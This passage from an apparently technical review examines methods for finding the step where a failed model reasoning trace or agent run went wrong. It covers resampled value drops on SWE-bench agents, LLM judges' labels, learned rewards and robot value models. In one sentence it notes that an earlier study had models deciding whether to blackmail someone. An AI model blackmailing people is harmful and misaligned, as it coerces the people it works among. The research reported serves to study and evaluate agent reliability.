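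Another difficulty is that a model may return to an idea after it is removed. Suppose a false claim lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.1, but when the claim is removed, the model makes it again later in three out of four rollouts. The average value without the original sentence is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, so the claim appears to lower the value by only 0.2 instead of 0.8. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by resampling until the idea no longer appears, and they call the number of attempts needed the sentence's *resilience*. They then measure the sentence's effect using only rollouts in which the idea never reappears.

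Macar and colleagues also found that models carried on as if nothing had changed after 24.5% of handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of insertions sampled from the model itself at that point in the trace. Their main experiments involved models deciding whether to blackmail someone, not mathematics. If models respond similarly in mathematical reasoning, a handwritten correction that fails to rescue a trace is weak evidence that the corrected step was harmless.

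Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, use replacement to find what they call the root cause of a failure. They define it as the earliest step for which some replacement, followed by a fresh continuation, leads to a right answer. Taken literally, this would nearly always be the first step. If a model can solve a problem at all, replacing its first step and starting again will succeed sooner or later. The method avoids this in practice by searching backwards from the end:

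1. The model attempts a problem up to eight times, until there is at least one right and one wrong solution to compare.
2. A language model breaks both solutions into small steps, matches those that do the same thing and records which steps depend on which.
3. Starting from the right answer, the search follows these dependencies back to the nearest step that both solutions share.
4. The suspects are the steps after that point in the failed solution that have no match in the successful one. The search replaces each suspect and lets the model continue.
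5. The first suspect whose replacement leads to a right answer gets the blame. If none does, the search moves further back.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows how often replacing the chosen step led to success within five rounds of searching. AgentDebug and AgenTracer are earlier methods for finding the decisive error in a failed run.

| Method | MATH problems | GSM8K | KodCode (programming) |
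|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDebug | 30.9% | 37.6% | 16.8% |
| AgenTracer | 27.3% | 46.2% | 11.5% |
| HPFA without the map of dependencies | 54.9% | 81.4% | 34.8% |
| HPFA | 64.6% | 76.9% | 53.4% |

Comparing a failed solution with a successful one accounts for much of the improvement. The dependency map helps on longer traces, where a mistake can be far from its consequences, but it lowers the result on GSM8K, whose traces average eight steps.

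These percentages measure how often the repair works, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare the chosen steps with errors that people had marked. A repair can work by luck, because one success in five attempts is enough. If a fresh continuation from some early step succeeds 20% of the time regardless of the replacement, at least one of five attempts will succeed 67% of the time. Replacing randomly chosen steps, with the same number of attempts, would show how much of the 64.6% comes from choosing the right step.

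Zhu and colleagues also used the steps found in this way to train a model to name the faulty step when given only a failed solution. The Qwen3 model then retried 83 MATH problems it had failed, and solved 19.3% of them when guided by the trained model's diagnosis, compared with 11.9% when guided by its own. The trained model's diagnosis also describes the error, so part of the gain may come from that description.

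## Restarting software agents from each step of a failed run

Shen and colleagues compared value drops with marked mistakes in the same failed runs of software agents. The agents tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with tests that check each fix. They restarted the agents from many points in each failed run to see how the chance of success changed. Language models and a person read the runs and marked the first mistake in each.

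Each agent has 100 steps per task, most of them shell commands, and a rollout from step $t$ gets only the remaining $100 - t$ steps.

### Choosing and replaying the runs

The main agent uses Qwen3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs. A failed run shows a clear drop in the chance of success only if the agent had a fair chance to begin with, so Shen and colleagues used only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts. The 84 failed runs on the 21 tasks that qualified make up 22% of all the agent's failures. More than half of the failures were on tasks the agent never solved.

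Restarting from step 30 requires the files to be exactly as they were after that step. To rebuild them, Shen and colleagues reran the recorded commands in a fresh container and compared the output and changed files with the recording after every step. They ignored harmless differences such as timestamps and dropped a run if anything else differed. About a quarter of the runs failed this check, mostly because a command had printed random values. That left 47 failed runs for the main agent and 60 for a second agent. The second agent uses a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and solved 34% of its runs.

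A restored snapshot can have the same files as the original run and still behave differently afterwards. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes a test on another benchmark, in which tools fail at random. Snapshots with identical fingerprints behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots had not stored the position in the random-number sequence. This is less of a problem for a value, which averages over random futures, and the final grades in that test never differed. Shen and colleagues checked that rollouts from the very start of five runs succeeded about as often as ordinary runs, but that check did not cover states restored from the middle of a run.

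### From coarse screening to a confirmed drop

Running 32 rollouts after every step of a 75-step run would take 2,400 rollouts. The schedule that Shen and colleagues designed uses 331 on average, because it concentrates them where the value seems to change:

1. *Screening* (111 rollouts): eight rollouts from the start, after every fifth step up to step 50, after every tenth step from there on, and just before the last step.
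2. *Bisection* (35): where the estimate falls by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring test points, a binary search that follows the larger fall down to a single step, with eight rollouts from each midpoint. The schedule does this for up to three such falls.
3. *Confirmation* (72): more rollouts at both ends of the largest drop, until each has 32.
4. *Point of no return* (58): up to 24 rollouts from points where none has succeeded so far.
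5. *Label probes* (55): at least 16 rollouts just before and just after each step that a judge marked.

Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed after step 10 and two of eight after step 15. The schedule tests step 12, where five succeed, so it searches between steps 12 and 15. Five also succeed after step 13, but only two after step 14. The drop is therefore at step 14, and the schedule runs 24 more rollouts after each of steps 13 and 14.

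A point of no return counts as certified only if all 24 rollouts from it fail, since a single success raises the upper confidence bound to 0.19, above the threshold of 0.15. By definition, the value must also stay low until the end of the run, but the schedule doesn't check this. In one run on the Sphinx documentation tool, the certified point is step 76, but all eight rollouts from step 96 succeeded. In one of the second agent's runs, the certified point is step 20, but five of eight rollouts from step 35 succeeded. Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more robust than the largest drop, but it is wrong in these two runs.

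### What the monotone fit hides

To remove spurious drops, Shen and colleagues fit each set of estimates with the closest curve that never rises. If four equally reliable estimates are 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 0, the fit averages the middle two and gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This removes the first drop and the rise after it, and shrinks the last drop from 0.75 to 0.5.

The fitted curve can hide real changes in the success rate. In one run on the web framework Django, two of eight rollouts succeeded after step 60 and all eight succeeded after step 70, but the curve stays level at 0.40 until step 85. The agent went from near-certain success at step 70 to failure, yet the curve shows a total drop of only 0.40.

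Shen and colleagues count two genuine recoveries in the 47 runs. Their test is strict. It requires the 95% intervals of the two estimates not to overlap, so a rise from one success in eight to six in eight doesn't pass. In total, 33 curves have a rise of at least 0.25 between neighbouring points. Most of these rises could be noise, but there were probably more than two recoveries.

### One run in detail

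A run on the plotting library Matplotlib has one of the clearest drops. The task was to fix the spacing between subfigures, and the agent had solved it in two of eight attempts.

| Step | What the agent does | Successful rollouts after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reads the code of the SubFigure class | 9 of 32 |
| 6 | Decides that another class, GridSpec, must handle the spacing, and searches for it | 0 of 32 |
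| 17 | States the wrong diagnosis in full | 1 of 16 |
| 23 | Edits the code for the first time | |
| 31 | Gets the first explicit sign of failure | |
| 49 | Runs a test, which passes | 0 of 16 |

The drop at step 6 is probably real. If the value had not changed, a split as uneven as nine successes to none would happen about one time in a thousand. The search command is harmless in itself, so the drop presumably comes from the idea behind it.

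Three of the four main judges marked step 17, the other marked step 49, and the human annotator chose step 20. None of them chose step 6, which was a file search. But step 17 is more useful than step 6 for someone who wants to know what the agent got wrong, because it is the first step where a reader can see the whole wrong diagnosis.

The location of the largest drop also depends on the step budget. When Shen and colleagues repeated the screening for this run with a full 100 steps for every rollout, the largest drop moved from step 6 to step 41. They used only eight rollouts per point, and with a value this low, one or two lucky successes could have moved the drop. But if step 41 is right, the agent could still have recovered from its wrong idea for another 35 steps after step 6, given a large enough step budget.

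### Where readers put the first mistake

The four main judges were the OpenAI models GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. They used a rubric from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which defines an error as a decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and took the task in a wrong direction. A step that only reads information does not count. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator with a software background labelled 30 of the failed runs under the same rubric. Shen and colleagues also mixed in ten successful runs without identifying them.

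| Reader | Before the largest drop | At it | After it | After the point of no return | "No mistake" | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (30 runs) | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
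| Human (30 runs) | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1 of 10 |

The four main judges named a step 162 times, and only seven of those labels (4.3%), all from the same three runs, were at the largest drop. This is a poor result, since a step chosen at random would be right about 2.6% of the time. The two GPT-6 judges had more near misses, coming within three steps of the largest drop in about a third of the runs, compared with about a tenth for a random step.

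The label probes are better evidence because they don't depend on finding the largest drop. The judges marked 95 different steps. The estimated value did not fall at 64 of them (67%), fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at four. These estimates are rough because they use only 16 rollouts on each side. A real drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would show no fall about a third of the time, so some of the 64 steps may have done slight harm. But a real drop from 0.5 to 0.2 would show no fall only about one time in 20, so the judges were clearly not finding the steps that removed most of the agent's chance of success.

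The 31 steps where the estimate fell don't show much either. If a step has no effect, the estimate will still fall by chance about 43% of the time when the value is 0.5, and less often when it is lower. The observed 33% is about what harmless steps would produce.

Shen and colleagues combine the labels that come after the largest drop with those where the value does not fall, and describe the total, 81%, as pointing to symptoms. That description does not fit all of them, because an early step that does not lower the value is not a symptom of a later loss, and only 3 of 138 labels are within one step of the first explicit failure signal. The result is also nearly automatic for the 43 labels after the point of no return, since there was almost no value left to lose.

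Two of the human annotator's 23 labels are at the largest drop. Only ten labels had enough rollouts on both sides to test, and the estimated value did not fall at five of them. This is too little data to compare people with models, but the annotator's careful reading did not reliably find the drop either.

The judges also disagreed with one another, much more than chess engines do about the same position. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer on 21 of the 57 failed and successful runs. The two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer on 52, so they hardly count as separate opinions. When asked three times about each of 20 runs, o3 gave the same answer every time on only five runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so on 19. People seem to agree with one another more. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, two annotators agreed on the step with a kappa of 0.73 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement),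 while the best of six judges matched the human label in only 27% of software runs.

A flag on a successful run can be correct, since Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. But the GPT-6 judges flagged eight of the ten successful runs, while the human flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged none, so most of the GPT-6 judges' flags on these runs were probably false alarms.

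The second agent's results are similar. The value did not fall at 63% of the judges' labels, and 14 of 217 labels were at the largest drop. Both GPT-6 judges flagged all ten of the agent's successful runs.

### Runs that lose their value gradually

The drop method, so far the standard for judging the labels, has a serious problem of its own. The drops along a failed run add up to its starting value, but they can be spread over many steps. Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if a single drop accounts for at least half of the loss on the fitted curve, and an *erosion* otherwise. Of the main agent's 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. In the median run, the largest drop accounted for 39% of the loss.

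One erosion comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Six of eight rollouts succeeded after step 5. At step 7 the agent formed the idea that the function cancel() was introducing an invalid value, and 20 of 32 rollouts from there still succeeded. The agent kept pursuing the idea, and its chance of success declined over the next twenty steps until the point of no return at step 28. The largest drop, about 0.12 at step 6, accounts for only a fifth of the loss. With 32 rollouts on each side, the standard error of a drop is about as large, so the estimates don't reliably distinguish step 6 from its neighbours. Both GPT-6 judges marked step 7, which is arguably the best answer to what went wrong.

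Shen and colleagues tested how reliably the schedule finds the largest drop by treating each fitted curve as the truth, simulating new rollouts from it and rerunning the schedule, 20 times per curve. The table shows how often the reruns found the largest drop at the same step as the original curve.

| Agent | All runs | Cliffs | Erosions | All runs, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 28% | 39% | 22% | 47% |
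| Second | 30% | 66% | 12% | 46% |

The method works well when there is one large drop in estimated value. On artificial curves with a single drop of at least 0.4, it located the drop to within one step 94% of the time. Most of the real failures did not have a single drop that large.

Skipping the confirmation stage halves the number of rollouts but lowers the main agent's figure from 28% to 16%. Starting from a judge's label doesn't help. In simulations, the schedule tested GPT-6.1 Sol's label first and found a drop of at least 0.25 there in only 40 of 940 attempts.

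If the measured largest-drop step is that unstable, even a perfect judge would often disagree with it. This could explain some of the low agreement, seven matches out of 162, but not all of it. The instability is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the largest drop as ground truth.

### Value captured

Shen and colleagues propose scoring a marked step by how much of the total loss happens near it. For a marked step $m$ and a margin of $k$ steps, the *value captured* is

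$$\mathrm{VC}_k(m) = \frac{\max(0,\; V_{m-1-k} - V_{m+k})}{V_0 - V_T},$$

where $V_T$ is the value at the end, which is zero for a failed run. Suppose a run starts at 0.8, and its value is 0.6 after step 8 and 0.2 after step 11. Marking step 10 with a margin of one captures (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or half of the loss. Marking step 9 or 11 would usually earn partial credit too, so the score doesn't depend on identifying a single step.

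With a margin of one, the two GPT-6 judges each capture 16% of the loss on average, GPT-5.5 captures 9% and o3 captures 5%. Choosing a random step captures 4%, and choosing the agent's first edit captures 7%. The human annotator's labels capture 14% on the smaller set of runs.

Ranking the judges by agreement with one another gives a different order. GPT-6 Luna, a small model that Shen and colleagues included for contrast, comes first by agreement but fourth by value captured. A benchmark that uses other models' labels as its answer key can therefore give a judge a high score for making the same choices as those models. Value captured avoids this problem, but it gives no credit for finding a false claim that did not lower the agent's chance of success.

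### What a restart gains

Locating a loss can help a controller decide when to abandon a failing run and start again. A fresh start at step $t$ has $100 - t$ steps left. Shen and colleagues estimate its chance of success by counting how many of the agent's eight original runs of the task succeeded within that many steps. Their *restart point* is the first step at which the estimated chance of success is at least 0.10 higher for a fresh start than for continuing. The table shows the estimated chance of success if a controller restarts at different points. The last two columns cover all runs of the same tasks, including those that would succeed without a restart.

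| Restart at | Failed runs only | All runs | Gain over never restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 | |
| Restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 | +0.13 |
| Largest drop | 0.26 | 0.56 | +0.12 |
| Point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 | +0.09 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
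| Step 10, always | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.07 |

The value curve's apparent large advantage over the judges depends on an assumption about successful runs. Shen and colleagues measured curves only for failed runs, and they assume that a controller using values would never interrupt a run that is going to succeed. They penalize the judges for such interruptions, at the rate at which each judge flagged the ten successful runs. On the failed runs alone, restarting at a GPT-6 label works slightly better than restarting at the restart point (0.32 against 0.29). Under the same assumption, the GPT-6 judges' gain would be about 0.14. The results show that these judges can't tell failing runs from successful ones, which matters a great deal for a controller, but not that the labelled steps are bad places to restart a run that is known to be failing.

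Shen and colleagues also carried out real restarts, with eight fresh runs for each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a prediction of 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. For 13 of the 30, however, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Starting again at that point is the same as continuing, so the two true chances must be equal. The rule chose step 0 only because the original eight runs had gone better by luck than the rollouts from the start. Separating these cases gives a clearer picture:

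| Restart point | Failed runs | Estimated success if continued | Success of the real restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 13 | 27% | 26% |
| A later step | 17 | 25% | 49% |
| All | 30 | 26% | 39% |

Restarting at step 0 made no difference, as expected, but restarting at later steps roughly doubled the success rate. The true advantage is probably somewhat smaller, because the rule tends to select steps where the value of continuing happened to be underestimated. The result is still good evidence that measured values can identify prefixes worth abandoning.

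A deployed agent could not use the method as it stands. Grading rollouts requires the task's tests, and anyone who has those tests and a successful rollout can keep the successful fix. A controller would need to predict failure with less computation. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tried this with the same Qwen3.6 model on SWE-bench Verified. They trained a small model to monitor each run and flag likely failures, and allowed it to stop about 25% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

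Restarting from scratch after an alarm raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8%. A small gain is unsurprising, since an improvement of 0.13 on the tasks that Shen and colleagues selected would be less than two percentage points across all 150. But alarms probably cancelled most of the benefit by interrupting runs that would have succeeded, which the offline estimate for values doesn't account for. When Wang and colleagues let the restarted agent inspect and reuse the edits from the abandoned run, it solved 71.8% of the tasks.

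### Whether the curve should be the reference

Shen and colleagues conclude that the curve measures the agent while a judge measures the text, and that the curve should be the reference. This is reasonable for deciding when to restart a particular agent, but the curve is not adequate as a general standard for locating mistakes.

The judges' rubric excludes steps that only read information, but 81% of the largest drops are at steps where the agent reads something. A judge could therefore follow the rubric and still miss most of these drops, unless it counted the reasoning behind the command as an error. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the first edit. The judges put 31% of their labels on edits, and a wrong edit is often the first step a reader can confidently call a mistake.

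The curve also changes with the step budget. In 4 of the 10 runs that Shen and colleagues screened again with a full budget, the largest drop moved later. For the second agent, it moved later in all ten, and in four of those it moved to the last step. This agent is slow, and 58% of its rollouts ran out of steps, so many of its early drops may mean only that it had too few steps left to finish, not that it had made a false claim about the code.

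The value of a prefix also depends on the agent that continues it, but the study doesn't show how much, because each agent continued only its own runs. Having the second agent continue the main agent's runs would have shown whether changing the agent moves the largest drop in value to a different step of the same run.

Labels can be useful even where they don't match a drop in estimated value. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on human labels of correct and incorrect steps, then used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench.

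The curve has a clear advantage over any label because it comes from running the agent rather than guessing what it would have done. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same advantage because it resamples a step and measures how the outcomes shift, although its validation used only synthetic cases. However, a drop applies to a whole step, including the agent's reasoning, its command and the output. In the Matplotlib run, the rollouts show that something about step 6 lowered the agent's chance of success, but blaming the belief about GridSpec is an interpretation.

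An experiment could test that interpretation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* proposes keeping the files fixed, changing one thing in the history the agent sees, and letting the agent continue. For this run, one could remove the sentence about GridSpec, keep the search and its output, and compare the success rates. If the value recovered, the false belief would be the cause of the drop. If it stayed near zero, the search result might have misled the agent, or the agent might have formed the same belief again.

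## Drops in learned rewards for agents and robots

Restarting an agent from each step shows how its chance of success changes, but it takes hundreds of rollouts per run and an environment that researchers can rebuild exactly. They can't unsend an email or return a robot to the moment before it dropped a cup. A learned reward avoids restarts because a trained model scores each step of the recorded run. Researchers can then look for the mistake at the step where the score falls most, but this works only if the score falls at the mistake rather than before or after it.

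### A step score from two versions of a model

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compute a step score from two versions of the same language model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Training raises the probability of text that tends to earn reward, so the change in probability shows what the model learned to prefer. For a token $a$ that follows the text $s$, they call the score the *progress advantage*:

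$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)}$$

A token scores 0.69β if training doubles its probability and −0.69β if training halves it. The constant β is positive and does not affect which step scores lowest.

Under certain conditions, this score equals a change in value. Training of this kind maximizes reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the earlier model. Let $Q$ be the expected future reward after a token, net of later penalties, and $V$ the value before it. The best possible trained model then satisfies

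$$\pi_{\text{after}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q-V)/\beta},$$

and taking logarithms gives $A = Q - V$. Because $Q$ averages over everything the environment might do next, the score leaves out the luck of a tool that fails at random, unlike a drop measured with rollouts.

The equality holds only if the trained model is the exact optimum for its training reward and the earlier model is the one from which training started. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check the first condition. Developers also rarely release the starting model, so for most model families Oh and colleagues used the publicly available base model instead.

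They measured the effect of substituting the base model for the true starting model by training a small model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They then used the score to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the true starting model, the chosen attempt was always successful. With the base model, the success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than with random selection. The reward is also whatever the developers rewarded in training generally, so this value isn't the chance of completing the task at hand.

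### The steepest fall on 184 failed runs

To locate a mistake, Oh and colleagues add up the step scores along a run and pick the step where the total falls most. If four steps score 0.3, 0.1, −0.7 and 0.2, the running totals are 0.3, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, and the largest fall is at step 3. The rule always picks the step with the lowest score, so it flags a step even when every score in the run is positive.

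They tested it on Who&When, a set of 184 labelled failed runs published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Teams of agents built on GPT-4o produced the runs. An automatically assembled team produced 126 runs of at most ten turns, and a hand-crafted team produced 58 runs averaging 52 turns. For each run, people marked the *decisive error*, the earliest error responsible for the failure.

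Oh and colleagues report that the steepest fall rivals AgenTracer on the hand-crafted runs but is less competitive on the others. AgenTracer learned from about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps, while progress advantage avoided that labelling work. But Oh and colleagues describe the task as hard even for AgenTracer, so matching it doesn't mean the steepest fall locates mistakes reliably. They did not test a prompted judge on these runs.

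The set-up may explain some of the difficulty. The scoring models read at most 16,384 tokens and cut off the beginning of any longer input. In the hand-crafted runs, the decisive error comes at about turn 15 on average, so when a run is too long, the error may be in the part that is cut off and not scored.

A separate experiment with customer-service agents raises doubts about whether drops in the score show when mistakes happen. The average scores of successful and failed runs differ from the start on airline tasks but stay close until the end on retail tasks. Either the score responds late to mistakes, or the mistakes come late because a single final tool call often decides a retail task.

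### Finding the decisive error without a value

Other methods tested on the same failures show what accuracy is possible without estimating value. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use a collection of failed runs in which nobody has marked the mistakes. Their method, SOAP, works as follows:

1. An open model reads each run, and the method averages the model's internal activations over each step to get one vector per step.
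2. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the vectors vary. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions mostly describe ordinary behaviour.
3. A step that projects only weakly onto a chosen band of these directions gets a high error score.
4. Each step then receives extra points from later steps that depend on it, as measured by the model's attention.

The last stage addresses what Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call *downstream contamination*. A wrong tool argument may look plausible, while the error messages and retries that follow look much worse. Suppose the wrong argument scores 0.4, the final retry scores 0.9, and only the retry draws on the argument. If the method passes back 60% of the later score, the argument's score rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94, which is higher than the retry's. A learned score that reacts to visible trouble might need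 this correction, but an exact value drop would not, because it measures only the damage each step adds.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer prompted judges on the same benchmark, along with its own system, which lists the errors in a run and checks whether the agent later repaired each one. The table shows how often each method identified the exact labelled step.

| Method | Tested by | Short runs | Hand-crafted runs |
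|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the whole run | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| StepFinder, trained on runs with inserted errors | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| ErrorProbe, a prompted analyser and verifier | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the whole run | Qi and colleagues | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| TrajDebug | Qi and colleagues | 48.4% | 22.4% |
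| SOAP | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP scores highest on the hand-crafted runs, but it was tested on only 29 of them, so its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be chance. It also relies on some step labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled runs to choose settings such as the band of directions. Passing scores back to earlier steps raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the hand-crafted ones, where contamination can build up most.

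The best of these methods misses the labelled step in more than half of the short runs and about two thirds of the long ones. Any method based on falling rewards should at least match their accuracy before anyone uses it to identify the step at fault.

### Dating a robot's failure by its largest decline

Robotics gives a more direct test of falling values. A robotic *value model* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a number for how well the task is going. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such models, and general models prompted to do the same job, on 35 tasks for two-armed robots. People steering the robots by remote control produced runs with a single error, and annotators marked where each error began.

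To find when the failure happened, Liu and colleagues sample the value five times a second and measure the largest fall between any earlier and any later reading. They then ignore reversals smaller than a fifth of that fall, take the largest remaining decline, and place the failure at the peak just before it.

Suppose the readings are 0.20, 0.50, 0.45, 0.70, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.10. The largest fall is 0.60, from 0.70 to 0.10, so the filter ignores reversals below 0.12. This removes the dip to 0.45 and the small rise to 0.52, leaving a single decline from 0.70. The rule therefore places the failure at the fourth reading, whereas a rule based on the largest drop between neighbouring readings would choose the seventh. The filter suits failures that unfold gradually, which the largest-drop rule handled badly in software agents.

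The next table shows the average distance between the predicted and marked start of the failure, as a share of the run's length. Flora is a value model trained to grade partial outcomes, and Robo-Dopamine estimates progress by comparing images with a demonstration of the task.

| Source of the values | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Flora | 25.5% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 preview, 4 billion parameters | 26.2% |
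| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.7% |
| Random numbers | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.9% |
| A constant value | 72.4% |

Of the 24 model set-ups, 14 did worse than random numbers. Always guessing the midpoint of the run is an even simpler baseline, and it does better than all of them. When a value never declines, Liu and colleagues assign the largest possible error, which is the distance from the failure to the farther end of the run. That distance always equals half the run plus the distance from the failure to the midpoint. A constant value has an average error of 72.4% of the run, so the failures must lie 22.4% of the run from the midpoint on average. Guessing the midpoint would therefore give an average error of 22.4%, which is lower than Flora's. Similarly, the length rule beat probes on mathematical traces.

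A model can be almost exact on some runs and far off on others, which an average distance doesn't show. In one run that Liu and colleagues illustrate, the 8-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine 2.0 preview misses by 2.5%, while two other value models, RoboMeter and RoboFAC, miss by 9.9% and 45%. RoboFAC's value falls near the failure, but it falls further during an earlier stretch where nothing is wrong.

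Often the value doesn't fall during a failure, and in those cases no filter can recover a drop. In runs where the robot made an error and carried on, Flora's value declined during the marked failure 54.7% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol's 53.9%.

### Attempted recovery and actual recovery

A value model should also distinguish a robot that is trying to fix an error from one that has fixed it. Liu and colleagues compared runs that begin with the same failure but differ in whether the repair succeeds. In both cases, they expect the value to fall during the failure and rise while the robot attempts the repair. Once the outcome is visible, the value should keep rising if the repair worked and fall if it did not.

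| Model | Value rises after a successful repair | Value falls after a failed repair | Every stage right in a failed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 89.3% | 41.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.1% | 48.4% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 45.6% | 14.3% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 preview, 8 billion | 85.1% | 48.5% | 38.4% |
| RoboFAC | 53.3% | 64.6% | 36.2% |

Most of these models confuse the two. Their values respond somewhat to the outcome, but fall less than half the time after a failed repair. RoboFAC catches more failed repairs but misses many successful ones. Guessing each direction at random would get all three stages of a failed repair right 12.5% of the time, so Claude Opus 5.5 is barely above chance on that measure.

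The test for locating failures in time leaves out runs with a failed repair, where a false rebound in value would cause the most error. For example, if the value rebounds while the cup is still on the floor, a rule that looks for the point of no return will place that point too late.

### Decisive errors and first errors

The labels in these tests do not all mark the same thing. Qi and colleagues call a step a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have turned failure into success, provided that everything afterwards went correctly. Taken literally, this could make almost any error decisive, since a run usually succeeds if everything after the corrected step goes well. Annotators avoid this by excluding errors that the agent later repaired.

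That exclusion matters because a failed run can contain many errors. Qi and colleagues had people mark every error in 50 failed runs, which yielded 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, with one decisive error in each run. Of the 331 others, the agent repaired 62%, another 31% persisted to the end, and the rest had no effect. A method can therefore find the decisive error while missing an earlier one, so a good score on Who&When is not evidence that it finds the first error. Results on RoboValue don't show this either, because each run in its dating test contains only one error.

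*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to locating the first false step. People labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs of tool-using agents as correct, neutral or wrong, with 89.1% agreement between annotators. A step can be labelled wrong even if the run succeeds, and 14% of the steps in successful runs on one question-answering dataset were wrong. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that leads nowhere, so a failed search isn't automatically an error.

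The strongest of the 20 language models that Fan and colleagues tested, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. They suggest that errors cascade, which makes a root cause harder to recognize than its consequences. Their labelling rule also widens the gap, because once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it counts as wrong until the agent corrects the error. A judge that detects the problem late can therefore still label many steps correctly.

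As with step labels in mathematics, one false alarm before the error is enough to make a method pick the wrong step. The accuracy of a judge or a learned reward on single steps therefore overstates how well it locates mistakes.
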